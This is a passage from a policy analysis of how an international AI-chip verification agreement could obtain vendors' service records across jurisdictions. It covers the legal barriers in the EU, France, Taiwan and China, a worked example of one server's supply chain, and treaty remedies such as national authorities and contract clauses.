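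The EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosures that European or national law requires or allows. A European law that ordered server builders to answer a verifier's questions would therefore protect them from trade-secret claims by their customers.

French companies face an older restriction. A 1968 law, strengthened in 1980, forbids sending commercial or technical documents abroad as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings. Offenders risk six months in prison. The ban is subject to international treaties, so an agreement that covered American requests would let Eviden, the French company that built Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, answer them. Without one, Eviden might need the French government's advice first.

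### Taiwan's treaty problem

Taiwanese companies build a large share of the world's AI servers, so a verifier would need their logs more than any European company's. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Customer lists and defect rates could qualify. People who steal trade secrets for use abroad, including in mainland China, face one to ten years in prison. An employee who gave a verifier the log without the company's permission could face serious legal risk.

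Taiwan's data-protection law also lets the government restrict transfers of personal data abroad for reasons including major national interests. As in Europe, a builder could mostly avoid this problem by removing names from the records. Taiwan's government could also order companies to share the remaining information if its parliament passed the necessary law.

Whether Taiwan could join the agreement is a harder question. It lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and can't join most treaties as a state, because China claims it as a province. It isn't a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the convention's members can't sell it some of the listed chemicals.

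The IAEA found a way around the same problem. It still inspects nuclear material in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement that also involves the United States, although the People's Republic of China took over China's place at the agency soon afterwards. Taiwan has also accepted the wider inspection measures of the Additional Protocol. A chip verifier could use a similar arrangement, but China would have to tolerate it, and Taiwan would have to let an organisation in which China has influence read its companies' files. Taiwan might be more willing to accept an auditor who reported only mismatches than one who copied the log.

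### One server under four jurisdictions

Suppose a Taiwanese builder puts eight Nvidia GPUs in a server and sells it to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a Malaysian company for a data centre in Johor. A year later, one of the GPUs fails. The operator contacts the reseller, the reseller contacts the builder, and the builder sends a replacement and makes its own warranty claim with Nvidia.

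| Holder | What its records show | What would permit disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator | The address, the server's serial number and the GPUs now installed | The operator's consent or a Malaysian order |
| Singapore reseller | The operator's name, the sale and perhaps the first support request | The operator's consent where the contract requires it, or a Singapore order |
| Taiwanese builder | Which GPUs it put in the server, the reseller's name and both serial numbers from the repair | The reseller's consent where the contract requires it, or a Taiwanese order |
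| Nvidia | Which GPUs it sold to the builder, and the builder's claim | The builder's consent where the contract requires it, or a US order |
| BIS | The licence file, if the sale took place after the rule began, and anything it has demanded | A decision by the Secretary of Commerce or a new law |

No company in this chain is sure to have the whole history. The operator comes closest, but its records are the ones the verifier is trying to check. To trace the new GPU independently, the verifier would need Nvidia's or the builder's record of the replacement, the builder's link to the reseller, and the reseller's link to Johor. If each of the three companies had an 80% chance of getting permission in time, independently of the others, the verifier would have about a 50% chance of obtaining the full trace (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

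American law applies to much of this chain, and BIS could probably put together the whole trace without the other governments' help. National Law Review explains that a controlled chip remains under US export rules after a foreign company builds it into a server, so the Taiwanese and Singaporean sellers have duties to BIS. They are also likely to answer its questions because they depend on American chips.

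But once BIS had collected the records, American confidentiality law would apply to its copy. The builder's original would remain in Taiwan under Taiwanese law, and Taiwan's government could still send it to Malaysia. The same serial number could therefore be easy or hard to share depending on which government had obtained it. A verifier should ask the builder where it can, and use BIS's copy only to check that the builder's answer is complete.

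If Taiwan were outside the agreement, the verifier would lose the builder's file, including its record of which GPUs went into which servers. It could recover part of this by inspecting the server in Johor and reading the serial numbers of the server and its GPUs. Nvidia could then confirm that it had sold those GPUs to the builder, and the reseller could confirm that it had sold the server to the operator. This works for a server that the operator has declared, but it doesn't help find one that has left.

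### How a treaty could move the records

The most direct remedy is to require each government to make its vendors answer the verifier. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by requiring each member to pass national laws that make its companies comply. Such a law would override the ordinary confidentiality clauses in vendors' contracts, protect vendors' staff from trade-secret claims, and let a government fine companies that refused.

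National laws take time, and parliaments can add conditions. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American companies began filing their declarations only in 2000. The draft chip treaty allows 120 days. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and other countries might copy that exception for their own chips.

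A second remedy is to keep the logs in their home country. Each government would set up a national authority to collect its vendors' records, compare them with other countries' declarations and send the verifier only the results. For the Johor server, Taiwan's authority would confirm the GPU replacement without revealing the builder's other customers. The arrangement also suits China, since Huawei would give its log only to a Chinese office and Beijing could approve the results before they left the country.

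That approval is also its weakness, because a government that had hidden 5,000 domestic chips could report that everything matched. European nuclear inspections suggest a partial solution. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, keeps its own accounts and inspects sites, but the IAEA does its own checks and draws its own conclusions. A chip verifier could similarly send staff to watch a national authority compare the lists. It could also test the authority by submitting serial numbers whose history the verifier already knew from another country. If the authority didn't recognise a chip that inspectors had seen, its list would be incomplete.

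Vendors could also obtain customers' consent in their sales contracts, without waiting for any government. Nvidia has already imposed a similar condition. Eastland reports that on 30 November the company announced that customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing power would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. A clause letting the vendor send service records to a treaty body would require less of customers than continuous tracking.

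Consent would deal with confidentiality clauses and most trade-secret objections. But a customer can't waive China's Article 36, because it protects the state's interests. Consent also wouldn't bind a second-hand buyer or a smuggler who never signed the contract. A government might even order its companies not to sign, as China could if Nvidia's terms meant sending data to Washington.

An agreement would probably need all of these remedies for different countries. Contract clauses could apply immediately to new sales, national laws would cover older ones, and China and perhaps France would prefer their own authorities to send the results. The verifier would have to accept uneven evidence across countries and inspect more often where the records were weaker.

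### When one country hosts most of the vendors

Even if American and Chinese vendors had the same duties to share records, the two countries would not learn equally much about each other's chips. Suppose American companies supply 90% of the chips in both countries and Chinese companies supply the other 10%. If neither country trusts the other's vendors, the United States could use American vendors' records to check 90% of China's declaration, but China could check only 10% of America's. The real share China could check is probably near zero, because American data centres have little reason or freedom to buy Chinese chips.

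Washington would therefore learn a great deal about other countries' chips, but China could learn about America's only from American companies, which it might reasonably refuse to rely on. Washington would have the same problem with the chips that Huawei sells in China, and the problem would grow as China replaced American chips with its own. Each government has a reason to hide chips supplied by vendors it can pressure.

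Foreign suppliers could provide an outside check on American production. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan for most of its processors and largely on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea for memory. Each 80 GB H100 uses five working memory stacks, so 500,000 stacks would be enough for about 100,000 chips. South Korea could order its companies to report how many stacks they supply.

This would check Nvidia's worldwide output, but not how many of its chips were in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped four million chips and the verifier had located two million abroad with a 5% margin of error, the verifier's estimate for the United States would be uncertain by about 100,000 chips, which could be enough to hide a secret American project. China would therefore need its own nationals among the inspectors who read American vendors' logs, just as the United States would want Americans reading Huawei's.

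Countries with no large vendors have the least influence. Malaysia must ask Washington for the information it needs to satisfy American rules, and Washington could withhold that information in an unrelated trade dispute. An agreement could give each member that has filed its own register a right to the names of companies that vendors have supplied on its territory. With that right, Malaysia could have learned from vendors which of its data centres it had failed to list, without waiting for a decision by the American Secretary of Commerce.
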